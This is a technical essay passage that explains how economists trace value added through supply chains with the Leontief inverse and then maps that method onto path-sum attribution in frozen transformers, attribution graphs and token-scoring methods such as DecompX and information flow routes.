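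The size of the excess depends on the route. Koopman, Wang and Wei, in *Tracing Value-Added and Double Counting in Gross Exports*, imagine a doll that sells for $1.5 million in the United States (presumably a large batch of dolls). Whatever the route, it contains $1 million of American value and $100,000 from each of five other countries. If the five countries add their parts in turn and then ship the result to the US for finishing, recorded trade totals $1.5 million. If the American part goes abroad first and passes through all five countries before it returns, recorded trade totals $7.5 million.

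Removing the double counting can change conclusions. In gross trade figures for 2004, India appeared to specialize in exporting business services. Koopman and colleagues found the opposite when they counted value added, because manufactured exports from countries like Germany contain a lot of domestic business services that never appear as service exports in the gross figures.

### Input coefficients and the Leontief inverse

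Economists start with an input-output table, which lists how much each industry sold to every other industry and to final buyers, usually over a year. Dividing an industry's purchases from each supplier by its own output gives its input coefficients. In the four-country chain, S buys 2 from R and produces 3, so the coefficient from R to S is 2/3. The remaining 1/3 is S's value-added share.

The matrix $A$ holds all the input coefficients, with sellers in the rows and buyers in the columns. (This is a different matrix from the $A$ in rollout.) If $x$ is the list of outputs and $y$ is the list of sales to final buyers, then

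$$x = Ax + y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = (I-A)^{-1}y = By$$

In the first equation, all of an industry's output goes either to other producers or to final buyers. $B$ is the Leontief inverse, named after the economist Wassily Leontief. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the total output that industry $i$ must produce, directly and indirectly, for each unit of $j$'s product that reaches a final buyer.

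Output still includes purchased inputs, so the last step is to multiply each row of $B$ by that industry's value-added share. This gives $VB$, where $V$ is a diagonal matrix of the shares. Each column of $VB$ sums to 1 because the row of value-added shares is $\mathbf{1}(I-A)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones, and multiplying it by $B = (I-A)^{-1}$ gives back $\mathbf{1}$. The whole price of a final product is therefore divided among producers, with no part counted twice.

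In the chain, Z's share of the finished product is its value-added share, 1, multiplied by the input coefficients on the way to T, which gives 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 for R and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 for S. T's own value-added share is 1/4. Each country therefore gets 1 of the 4 that the consumer paid.

These calculations assume that an industry's output contains the same mix of origins no matter who buys it, which is called the proportionality assumption. Koopman and colleagues relaxed this assumption for China and Mexico, where many factories import parts only to assemble exports. They estimated separate coefficients for that kind of trade.

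### A two-country example

Koopman and colleagues give an example in which the US and China each have one industry and an output of 200. China exports only finished goods, while the US exports both parts and finished goods.

| Seller | Inputs for US producers | Inputs for Chinese producers | US final buyers | Chinese final buyers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
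| China | 0 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 200 |
| Value added | 100 | 100 | | | |

Dividing the inputs by the buyer's output gives the coefficients, and the rest follows:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.67 \\ 0 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}, \quad VB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.33 \\ 0 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both value-added shares are 0.5, so $VB$ is half of $B$. The second column of $VB$ shows that a third of the value of Chinese output is American, although American parts used directly account for only a quarter. The rest comes from the Chinese goods that Chinese producers use as inputs, which also contain American parts. If the American share is $s$, then $s = 0.25 + 0.25s$, so $s = 1/3$.

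The US exports 20 units of finished goods and 50 of parts, for a total of 70. China uses the parts to make 150 units of finished goods. It sells 80 of these domestically, containing 26.7 of American value, and 70 to the US, containing 23.3. Chinese buyers therefore absorb 20 + 26.7 = 46.7 of the value that the US exported, and the other 23.3 returns to the US.

China's exports are also 70, made up of 46.7 of Chinese value and the same 23.3 of American value. Each country therefore exports 70 but has only 46.7 of its own value consumed abroad. The difference in both cases is the 23.3 of American value that goes to China and returns in China's exports, so it appears in both countries' export statistics.

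Real economies fall between these two cases. In Los and Timmer's figures for seven countries in 2014, the domestic share of the value of exports ranged from 70% in Germany to 87% in the US.

### The inverse as a sum over supply chains

The Leontief inverse can also be written as an infinite series:

$$B = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

The entries of $A$ cover direct purchases, those of $A^2$ cover supply chains with two links, and so on. The one-link chain from the US to China contributes 0.25. Two chains have two links. American parts can go into other American parts that China buys (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125), or into Chinese parts that other Chinese producers buy (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). Chains with three links contribute 0.109, and those with four contribute 0.059. Chains with up to four links therefore account for 0.61 of the total of 0.67.

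The series converges if every industry adds some value. Each column of $A$ sums to 1 minus that industry's value-added share, so the largest column sum, $c$, is then below 1, and no column of $A^k$ can sum to more than $c^k$. In the two-country example, both columns of $A$ sum to 0.5, so each extra link halves the value still to be assigned, and the first ten terms account for 99.9% of the total. An industry that adds no value doesn't prevent convergence, as long as its chain of suppliers eventually leads to one that adds some. In the four-country chain, the series ends after $A^3$ because no supply chain has more than three links.

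Structural path analysis uses this idea to find which supply chains matter most. Defourny and Thorbecke (1984), in *Structural Path Analysis and Multiplier Decomposition within a Social Accounting Matrix Framework*, applied it to a table of the South Korean economy in 1968, which covered 29 production activities as well as groups of workers, other factors of production and households. According to this table, 1,000 won of extra demand for construction raises mining output by 68 won. The construction industry's direct purchases from mines account for 25.1% of the increase. Another 26.3% comes through its purchases of cement and similar products, whose makers buy from mines.

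Defourny and Thorbecke rank elementary paths, which visit no industry or group twice, rather than the separate terms of the series. They multiply each path's coefficient by a factor that covers all the loops attached to the path. In the two-country example, only one elementary path leads from the US to China, with a coefficient of 0.25. American producers' purchases from each other multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and Chinese producers' purchases from each other multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. The product is 0.67, the whole entry in $B$. The series divides this total among infinitely many chains, while structural path analysis assigns it all to one path, so the total doesn't determine how it should be divided.

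In the Korean data, Defourny and Thorbecke found that a path with four or more links very rarely carried more than half a percent of the total effect, and they limited their analysis to three links. Long paths could still be important as a group, since a thousand paths carrying 0.05% each would carry half of the total.

In a more recent example, Kammerath (2026), in *Visual Network Decomposition of the Leontief Inverse*, traces the electricity that goes into American beer. In a table of 402 commodities for 2017, nine supply chains covered 70% of that electricity. Aluminium cans, glass bottles and cardboard packaging accounted for 23% of the total, the kind of result people use path analysis to find. Getting well beyond 70% took very many more chains. This example covers one product and one input, so other cases may need many more paths or far fewer.

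The ranking also depends on how finely the table divides the economy. Like Defourny and Thorbecke, Kammerath folds some loops into the paths, in this case purchases of a commodity to make more of the same commodity. These loops make up 7.5% of all input purchases in the detailed American table, but 15.3% in a version that merges the commodities into 73 groups, because merging turns some links between different products into loops.

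### Rearranging the accounts or deleting a flow

Koopman and colleagues rearrange the accounting equations to assign every dollar of a country's gross exports to one of eight categories when there are two countries, or nine when there are more. Two of the categories are "pure" double counting, which arises when parts cross the border in both directions and the same value enters a country's exports more than once. In the two-country example, both are zero because China exports no parts.

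Los, Timmer and de Vries (2016), in a comment also titled *Tracing Value-Added and Double Counting in Gross Exports*, objected that this relied on complex manipulation of accounting identities. They proposed a method called hypothetical extraction, which has three steps:

1. Set the sales from one country to another to zero, both in $A$ and in the sales to final buyers.
2. Recalculate the exporting country's GDP, which is the total value added of its producers.
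3. Subtract the result from its actual GDP.

America's GDP in the example is 100. Without exports to China, its only final sales are the 30 units that Americans buy. These require an output of 60 and generate a GDP of 30. The value added in America's exports is therefore 100 − 30 = 70, which matches Koopman and colleagues' 46.7 + 23.3. If we delete China's exports instead, Chinese GDP falls by 46.7 and American GDP by 23.3, which also matches. According to Los and Timmer, economists unanimously agree on how to measure the domestic value added in a country's total exports.

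Extraction only recalculates from the original table, holding every other coefficient fixed. After we delete American exports, Chinese factories in the calculation still produce 150 units of finished goods, even though nothing replaces the American parts that made up a quarter of their inputs. In reality, producers would look for other suppliers and buyers would switch to other products. Los and Timmer therefore treat the result as an upper limit on how much GDP the exporter would lose, and consider it most useful for comparing one trading partner with another.

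### Why results for separate partners can exceed the total

Economists start to disagree when they want a figure for each trading partner. Los and Timmer change their four-country chain so that R carries out two stages. Z sells a part to R for 1, R sells to S for 2, S sells back to R for 3, and R sells the finished product to U for 4. R has added 2 in total, 1 at each of its stages.

If S stopped buying, R would lose the 1 it added before selling to S. If U stopped buying, R would lose the full 2, because the earlier stage would have no purpose either. These losses add up to 3, but R would lose only 2 if both flows were deleted together, because the value from its earlier stage passes through both and deleting either one removes it. Figures for where a country's value is finally consumed always add up to the total, because people consume value only once, even if it crosses borders several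 times.

The figures of 1 and 2 come from treating R's two stages separately. An input-output table would normally combine them if they belonged to the same industry, which changes the result of extraction. R's combined output is 6 and its value-added share is 1/3, so deleting its sales to S leaves an output of 4 and a GDP of 1.33, a loss of 0.67 instead of 1. The table applies the same share to both stages, although R's own value added was half of the output's value in the early stage and a quarter in the late one. Los and Timmer point out that when there are loops, many different production networks can produce the same table.

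In practice, the excess is small. Using data for 2014, Los and Timmer added up each country's results across all its partners and compared the sum with the result for its total exports. The sum was 1.8% too high for Germany, which has a lot of back-and-forth trade, 0.8% for China, 0.7% for the US, and 0.1% for Australia and Brazil, which mainly export raw materials.

A rival method by Wang and colleagues credits R with only 1 for its exports to U so that the figures add up. Los and Timmer accept this as valid accounting, but call the choice among such rules "essentially arbitrary". They prefer extraction because R would lose 2 if U stopped buying.

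Borin and Mancini (2019), in *Measuring What Matters in Global Value Chains and Value-Added Trade*, take a more conciliatory view. They argue that economists first have to choose a perimeter, meaning the border at which they check whether value has already crossed. If the perimeter is the exporting country's whole border, each unit of value counts once, and the results add up. Economists must still choose whether to assign it to the flow in which it first leaves the country or the one in which it last leaves. If the perimeter is the border with a single partner, value that earlier left for another partner still counts, and the results match those from extraction.

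| Rule | R's value in exports to S | R's value in exports to U | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count value when it first leaves R | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Count value when it last leaves R | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Extract each flow separately | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Borin and Mancini match each rule to a purpose. Counting at the first exit suits studies of how production is organised, and counting at the last exit suits studies of which buyers keep a country's producers in work. The single-partner perimeter is the right one for measuring how much of a country's GDP depends on trade with one partner, for example when relations between them deteriorate.

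They also borrow from extraction. To count value only when it first leaves the country, they set all the exporter's sales of parts to foreign producers to zero in $A$ before inverting the matrix. This cuts every supply chain at the exporter's border, so value that left earlier and came back isn't counted again.

Borin and Mancini's main correction to Koopman and colleagues concerns the foreign value in a country's exports. Koopman and colleagues counted domestic value once per exporting country but foreign value only once in all world trade. Borin and Mancini show that this worldwide perimeter can treat similar contributions differently. Suppose China's exports contain German parts that it bought directly and French parts that arrived through a third country. If foreign value counts only the first time another country re-exports it, the German value is counted as value added in China's exports,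 while the French value is classed as double counting. Borin and Mancini also found errors in how Koopman and colleagues carried out the worldwide count.

The effect can be large. Krantz (2026), in *Global Value Chain Decomposition with icio*, runs several versions on a small example table for Argentina, Turkey and Germany. Argentina's exports are 64.3, and all versions agree that 52.8 of this is domestic value added, 0.9 is domestic double counting and 10.6 has foreign origins. They disagree about the 10.6:

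| Version | Foreign value added | Foreign double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman and colleagues | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Borin and Mancini, worldwide perimeter | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Borin and Mancini, exporter's perimeter | 10.4 | 0.2 |

Miroudot and Ye (2020), in *Investigating double-counting terms in the value-added decomposition of gross exports*, argue that foreign value added should be zero under a worldwide perimeter, since every unit of it is already some other country's domestic value added. They also question any definition that relies on counting border crossings. An input-output table merges all the stages of production, so it doesn't show how many times a given unit of value crossed a border, and every method has to assume that number.

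## What does the economists' sum over paths become inside a transformer?

The Leontief inverse can add up every supply chain because economists treat the input coefficients in an input-output table as constants. A transformer's attention weights depend on the text, so no single table covers every prompt, but each weight has a definite value on any one prompt. If we record these values and hold them fixed, attention becomes a set of weighted averages with known weights, and the economists' calculation applies almost unchanged. A frozen pass is a run of the model with such values held fixed.

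### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this idea to take small models apart. They mostly studied transformers that have attention but no MLPs. In a frozen pass through such a model, each layer multiplies the hidden states by $I + F$, where the identity $I$ is the residual connection and $F$ is everything the layer's heads add. For two layers,

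$$(I + F_2)(I + F_1) = I + F_1 + F_2 + F_2F_1$$

The left side has one factor per layer, and the right side has one term per kind of path. In the term $I$, a token's embedding passes through the residual stream unchanged. In $F_1$ and $F_2$, one layer's heads move it, and in $F_2F_1$ a head in layer 1 moves it and then a head in layer 2 does. Since each $F$ is a sum over heads, $F_2F_1$ splits into one term for each pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head, because it acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For instance, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

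Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had derived the same structure earlier that year, and Elhage and colleagues credit them for it. They write the output as

$$\sum_{\text{paths}} P_{\text{path}}\, X\, W_{\text{path}}$$

plus a constant. $X$ holds the token embeddings, one per row. $P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the attention matrices along the path, and it determines which positions the content comes from. $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the matrices that each head applies to the vectors it reads, and it determines what happens to the content on the way.

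Take the first two positions of the rollout example again. In layer 1, position 2 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to positions 1 and 2, and in layer 2 it gives 0.5 to each. Position 1 can attend only to itself. To keep the arithmetic short, let every hidden state be a single number. The head in layer 1 passes on what it reads unchanged, and the head in layer 2 multiplies what it reads by −0.4. Four paths lead from token 1 to position 2:

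| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head moves it to position 2 | Residual connection | 0.60 |
| Residual connection | Head moves it to position 2 | −0.20 |
| Head copies it at position 1 | Head moves it to position 2 | −0.20 |
| Head moves it to position 2 | Head reads it at position 2 | −0.12 |

Token 1's paths add up to 0.08 and token 2's own paths add up to 1.12. If both embeddings are 1, the final state at position 2 is 1.20, and token 1 accounts for less than 7% of it. Rollout gives token 1 a share of 47.5% because it uses only the attention weights, which don't show that the second head subtracts.

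### The inverse that always ends

To get the Leontief form, write $T_l = I + F_l$ for layer $l$ and stack the hidden states of all layers into one long list $h$. Let $e$ be a list of the same length with the embeddings in its first block and zeros everywhere else. Then $h = Mh + e$, where $M$ holds the map from each layer to the next. This has the same form as the economists' $x = Ax + y$, and so does the solution, $h = (I-M)^{-1}e$. With two layers,

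$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ T_1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & T_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-M)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ T_1 & I & 0 \\ T_2T_1 & T_2 & I \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left block takes the embeddings to the final hidden states. Multiplying by $M$ moves everything up one layer. After $L$ multiplications the embeddings have reached the top, and one more multiplication leaves nothing. So $M^{L+1} = 0$, which makes $M$ nilpotent in mathematical language, and

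$$(I-M)^{-1} = I + M + M^2 + \cdots + M^L$$

holds exactly.

The economists' series converges only if value shrinks as it goes around loops of industries. *Upstreamness and downstreamness in input-output analysis from local and aggregate information* (2020) expresses roughly this condition as a spectral radius below 1. A transformer's layers contain no loops, so the sum ends after $L$ steps however large the entries are. In the example, the sum is finite even though $T_1$ doubles the content of position 1.

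Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, proves the corresponding result for gradients in ordinary feedforward networks. The proof doesn't cover attention, but the argument extends to a frozen transformer because it requires only that each layer feed only later ones. *SCAN* (2026) justifies a closed form for total attribution by requiring the matrix to have a norm below 1, which is sufficient but unnecessary when no path can loop. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) attributes the outputs of vision-language models to tokens, and proves that the formula is exact using the fact that its links between tokens run in only one direction.

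Rollout is the same calculation with much simpler entries. Replacing each $T_l$ with rollout's matrix for that layer turns the bottom-left block into $A_L \cdots A_1$, the rollout scores. Rollout has one non-negative number for each pair of positions, while the full version has a matrix (768 by 768 in BERT-Base) that can shrink, rotate or reverse a vector.

### Why totals are cheap and lists are not

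In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path goes through one head or the residual connection in each layer, so there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. Listing a million per second would take around nine months. This count leaves out MLPs and treats a path as a sequence of heads, even though each head reads from many source positions.

Dong and colleagues count $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. In this model, 144 paths pass through one head and 9,504 through two, while more than three quarters of all paths pass through 11 or 12. The long paths probably matter less than one would expect from their number. Dong and colleagues proved that, within limits on the size of the weights, a path through many heads delivers nearly the same vector to every position, and conclude that attention networks with residual connections rely heavily on short paths.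 Defourny and Thorbecke found something similar in the Korean economy, where a single long supply chain rarely carried much.

The total is cheap for the same reason that it's easy to compute $(a+b)(c+d)(e+f)$ without writing out all eight products. We add within each layer and then multiply, so 12 layers take 12 steps. To explain one output, we can start at that output and work down through the layers once, which gives the total for every input token in a single backward pass. If we want the whole inverse, *Chimera* (2025) uses a shortcut that works for any graph without loops:

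$$(I-A)^{-1} = (I+A)(I+A^2)(I+A^4)\cdots$$

Seven factors cover every path with up to 127 links.

Elhage and colleagues also split the total by the number of heads involved, again without listing paths. They first run the model and record its attention weights. They then rerun it with those weights fixed, saving each head's output but replacing it with zero, so that only the direct path from the embeddings remains. In the next run they insert the saved outputs, which adds all paths through one head, and save the new outputs. Each further run allows one more head per path, and the change in loss shows how much the added paths matter. In their two-layer model, the virtual heads mattered little for the loss, though they expected these to matter more in larger models.

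However, a total doesn't show which paths produced it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) computes each token's credit exactly, but when it lists individual paths it drops any piece of credit below 0.001, because the number of paths grows very rapidly with depth. A token's total can therefore be reliable even if much of it came through paths too weak to be listed.

### How far the comparison with economics goes

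Elhage et al. and Dong et al. derive their sums from the structure of the network, without reference to economics. *NMF-FFB* (2025) compares a machine-learning model's inverse to Leontief's, but that model isn't a transformer, and its hidden factors feed back on one another in loops. The correspondence below is therefore an interpretation and should be judged by how well the parts fit.

| Input-output economics | Frozen transformer | Where they differ |
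|---|---|---|
| Industry | A position at one layer | Industries trade in loops, but layers feed only later layers |
| Input coefficient | The map from one hidden state to another | A matrix, whose effect can be negative |
| Value added | Token embeddings, plus anything that biases and MLPs supply | Tokens enter only at the bottom, whereas every industry can add value |
| Final demand | The output that somebody wants explained | The researcher chooses it |
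| Leontief inverse | $(I-M)^{-1}$ | Ends after $L$ steps and needs no convergence condition |
| Double counting | Counting content again each time a head moves it | Attention totals also ignore how much each head moved |

The last row describes an easy mistake, which is to add up the attention a token's position receives over all layers and treat the total as the token's importance. Suppose four positions each start with their own token, worth 1. Position 2 attends to position 1 in layer 1, position 3 attends to position 2 in layer 2, and position 4 attends to position 3 in layer 3, each with a weight of 1. All other attention goes to a sink that passes on nothing. The heads move 1, then 2, then 3 tokens' worth of content, and position 4 ends up with 4.

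These are the export figures from the four-country chain, and they add up to 10 for the same reason. In the path sum, each token has one path to the last position and accounts for a quarter of the result. The attention totals are one unit each for tokens 1, 2 and 3 and zero for token 4. Half of what the head moved in layer 2 came from token 1, but the whole unit of attention for that move is counted under token 2. Token 1's unit comes from the earlier move.

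The larger difference is that the terms in the economists' sum can't be negative, because an industry can't buy a negative amount of steel. The contributions in a frozen pass usually add up to a logit (the model's raw score for a candidate next token), and many of them are negative.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split logits into the contributions of individual MLP units and attention channels and measured how much they cancel. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net support for it, so each unit of net support was the difference between roughly eight units for the token and seven against it. Because of this cancellation, a prediction depends on 3,000 to 200,000 components when judged by absolute size, but a few dozen are enough to reach most of the net support.

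A small net total also makes percentages explode. If two tokens contribute 5 and −4.9, their shares of the total are 5,000% and −4,900%. Chen, Plaat and van Stein deal with this by never letting the denominator fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. Here it would be 7.92 instead of 0.1, and the shares become 63% and −62%. These are easier to work with, but they no longer add up to 100%, so some of the credit disappears at every step where there is heavy cancellation. (Attention flow avoids the issue only because it has no negative values at all. A pipe can't have a negative capacity.)

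### Credit that belongs to no token

In economics, every stage can add value of its own. Similarly, a transformer's biases and MLPs write things into the residual stream that weren't in the prompt.

In an attention-only model, a bias adds the same vector at every position. Because attention weights sum to 1, averaging that vector over positions leaves it unchanged. Dong and colleagues use this to combine the biases from all layers into a single term that doesn't depend on the input.

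MLP outputs are harder to divide among tokens. Suppose a neuron outputs $2a + b - 1$ whenever this is positive, where $a$ comes from token A, $b$ comes from token B, and −1 is a bias. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, A contributes 2, B contributes 0.5, and the bias brings the output down to 1.5. Chen, Plaat and van Stein leave biases out because they carry no information about the input. This gives A 80% of the credit and B 20%, but these are shares of 2.5, while the neuron's output is 1.5.

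The neuron then multiplies its output by a vector of learned weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose it responds to an athlete's name and writes a vector that makes "basketball" more likely. The name determined whether the neuron fired, but the connection to basketball came from training. Chen, Plaat and van Stein recognise that what a neuron writes is a parameter, and they pass all of its credit to whatever activated it. This is reasonable if the question is which part of the prompt to change. An economist would object that this is like crediting a factory's whole value added to its suppliers. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualisation tool, is closer to the economists' practice because its flow diagrams show MLP blocks as places where information enters. In its example, one block in layer 29 carries 1.7% of the flow.

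The neuron's calculation also splits cleanly only because we held fixed its gate, the factor by which it scales its input. When gates change with the input, MLPs don't distribute over sums. For example, a neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise gives 1 for an input of 2 − 1, but applying it to 2 and −1 separately and adding the results gives 2 + 0 = 2. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The residual expansion* made this objection to a version of the path sum that included ordinary MLPs.

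In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the gates free and add a correction, here −1, which they call compensation. They split each layer of GPT-2 Small into 29 parts: the residual connection, 12 heads, the MLP acting on the layer's input, the MLP acting on each of the 12 heads' outputs, two compensation terms and one term for biases. The parts add up to the layer's exact output, but this is not evidence that the split is right, because compensation is defined as whatever the other parts don't account for. Their paths also omit whatever compensation and biases contribute.

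### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graph, which maps how a model arrived at a particular next token, is the closest thing to a working input-output table for a language model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using many features. A feature is a unit that tends to respond to something specific, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The transcoder is cross-layer, so each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

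Ameisen and colleagues then freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scales at the values from the prompt. A feature computes a weighted sum of what it reads and stays at zero unless that sum passes a threshold. Between one feature's output and another feature's weighted sum, there are now only residual connections and frozen heads, and both are linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is therefore

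$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed number for that prompt. To get $w_{s \to t}$, they add up every path through heads and residual connections from $s$ to $t$, with one backward pass per target. So each edge already contains an expansion like that of Elhage and colleagues, and paths through several features are built from these edges. A feature's incoming edges add up to its weighted sum.

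When the research model runs on the transcoder alone, its top prediction matches the original model's on only 50% of a set of test prompts, chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of the MLP outputs back in as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes and make it reproduce the model's output exactly. Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none, so the graph shows what they contribute but not what produced it, as with imports from a country missing from the economists' table. On one prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

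These graphs can have millions of edges, so people need to know which nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With $A$ now standing for the resulting matrix, targets in rows and sources in columns, the influence of every node on every other along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

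This is the Leontief inverse without its first term. The rows of $B$ that belong to the output tokens, averaged by the probability of each token, show how much each node influences the output. (The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities without transposing it first. Taken literally, this gives zero for every node, since nothing leads out of an output.)

In a small constructed graph, feature F receives 4 from token 1 and 1 from an error node. Feature G receives 2 from token 2, −1 from F and 1 from an error node. The output receives 3 from F and 1 from G. After rescaling, F supplies 0.75 of the output's input, G supplies 0.25, and F supplies 0.25 of G's input. F's influence on the output is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.8125. Token 1's influence is 0.8 × 0.8125 = 0.65, token 2's is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the error nodes account for the remaining 0.225.

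These three figures sum to 1, as the shares in a column of $VB$ do, but they omit the signs. F supports the output directly but also reduces it by suppressing G. If the signs were kept, F's score would be 0.75 − 0.0625 = 0.6875. The edges in the graph do keep their signs. For example, when the model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative ones to "football".

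Ameisen and colleagues use the same quantities to grade their graphs. The replacement score is the total influence of the token embeddings, 0.775 in the constructed graph, and the rest belongs to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes and averages these fractions, with more weight on influential nodes. In the constructed graph it is 0.89. For one real prompt, they report:

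| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete, but far less of the influence in the second can be traced back to tokens. Path length seems to explain most of this difference. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If about a fifth of the influence is lost to error nodes at each link, $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ should remain, close to the reported scores. This check is rough because it combines figures from different prompts. Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence comes from error nodes, so the tokens' scores are shares of the 61% that the method could trace.

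Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by ranking its nodes by influence and keeping the top ones that together account for a chosen fraction of the total. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default fraction of 0.8 left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while 0.95 left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. They say they chose the defaults by hand to make graphs readable.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence predicts what happens when they switch features off. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature's activity. They kept attention frozen, so the tests couldn't detect effects that work by changing where heads attend. They suspect "National" contributes mostly in this way when the model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", because the word has very little influence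 in the graph. When they disturbed the original model and its linearised copy in the same way, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences compounded over further layers, so a claim about a long chain of features needs more checking than a claim about a single edge.

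## How do newer methods carry each token's share through every component?

In a frozen pass, every hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each path that leads to it. To turn this sum into token scores, a method has to measure the vectors and handle the steps where the model isn't linear. Methods since 2020 differ mainly in how they do these two things.

### From attention weights to vectors

An attention weight is a poor measure of a token's contribution because the head multiplies it by a value vector, and some value vectors are much longer than others. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. After the head's output matrix transforms them, A's value vector has length 0.1 and B's has length 4. A then adds a vector of length 0.09 to the residual stream, which is less than a quarter of the 0.40 that B adds, even though A gets nine times as much attention.

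*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring this length, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the transformed value vector. GlobEnc (2022) extended this from attention to the whole encoder layer and combined the layers with rollout. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced ALTI, which scores each vector by how close it is to the sum and combines the layers in a similar way.

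These methods reduce each vector to a single number before moving to the next layer, so they can't detect later cancellation. If a token's information reaches a position by two paths, as (3, 0) and (−3, 1), the two lengths add up to about 6.2, but the vectors add up to (0, 1), which has length 1. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping a separate vector for each token through the whole model, including the MLPs, and converting the vectors to numbers only at the prediction.

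The choice between the two approaches affects which tokens come out on top. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, used GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts for Llama 3 8B by dropping the lowest-scoring 20% of tokens. Accuracy on question answering fell from 81% to 80% with GlobEnc and to 75% with DecompX. On a reasoning task it fell from 79% to 50% with GlobEnc and to 65% with DecompX. (The scores came from a small BERT model, so they don't describe what happened inside Llama.)

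### Scoring vectors by their closeness to the sum

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's measure to map the most important connections behind a prediction. If a hidden state $y$ is the sum of several vectors $z_j$, the score of each one is

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

divided by the total for all of them. Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, −1) add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 3, 1 and 0, so they get 75%, 25% and nothing.

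An attention block has one vector for each combination of head and source position, plus one for the residual connection. An MLP block has only two, the MLP's output and the residual connection. An MLP doesn't move information between positions, so the method can leave its output whole. The procedure starts at the final hidden state, keeps every connection whose score exceeds a threshold (0.01 to 0.04 in the experiments), and repeats from the hidden states at the lower end of those connections.

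The method starts from a hidden state rather than a candidate word, so its routes are the same whichever next word we ask about. Its scores can't be negative, so a vector that opposes the sum gets zero. Large vectors that nearly cancel can also get zero. For example, (5, 0) and (−4, 0) add up to (1, 0), but both score zero because each is further from the sum than the sum's length of 1.

The map also depends on how finely the method divides each component. Ferrando and Voita found that MLPs generally score higher than attention heads, which they say is expected because the method treats each MLP as one piece but splits attention into many. Economists have the same problem when they merge industries.

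This method took 5 seconds to map a task over 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for one that replaces activations and reruns the model. The speed made it practical to study large amounts of ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita found that in most layers of Llama 2 7B, attention and the MLPs add almost nothing to the hidden state at the first full stop in a text, and later positions use it like the start marker. This happens even when the full stop is the one in "St. Thomas".

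*Tracing the Evidence* measures how far each vector points in the direction of the attention block's total update, then adds up the results across heads and sets negative totals to zero. If two heads read the same token and contribute 3 and −2 in that direction, the token's score is based on 1. Ferrando and Voita score each head separately, so a negative contribution from one head can't reduce the credit from another.

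### One vector per token, or one vector for the target

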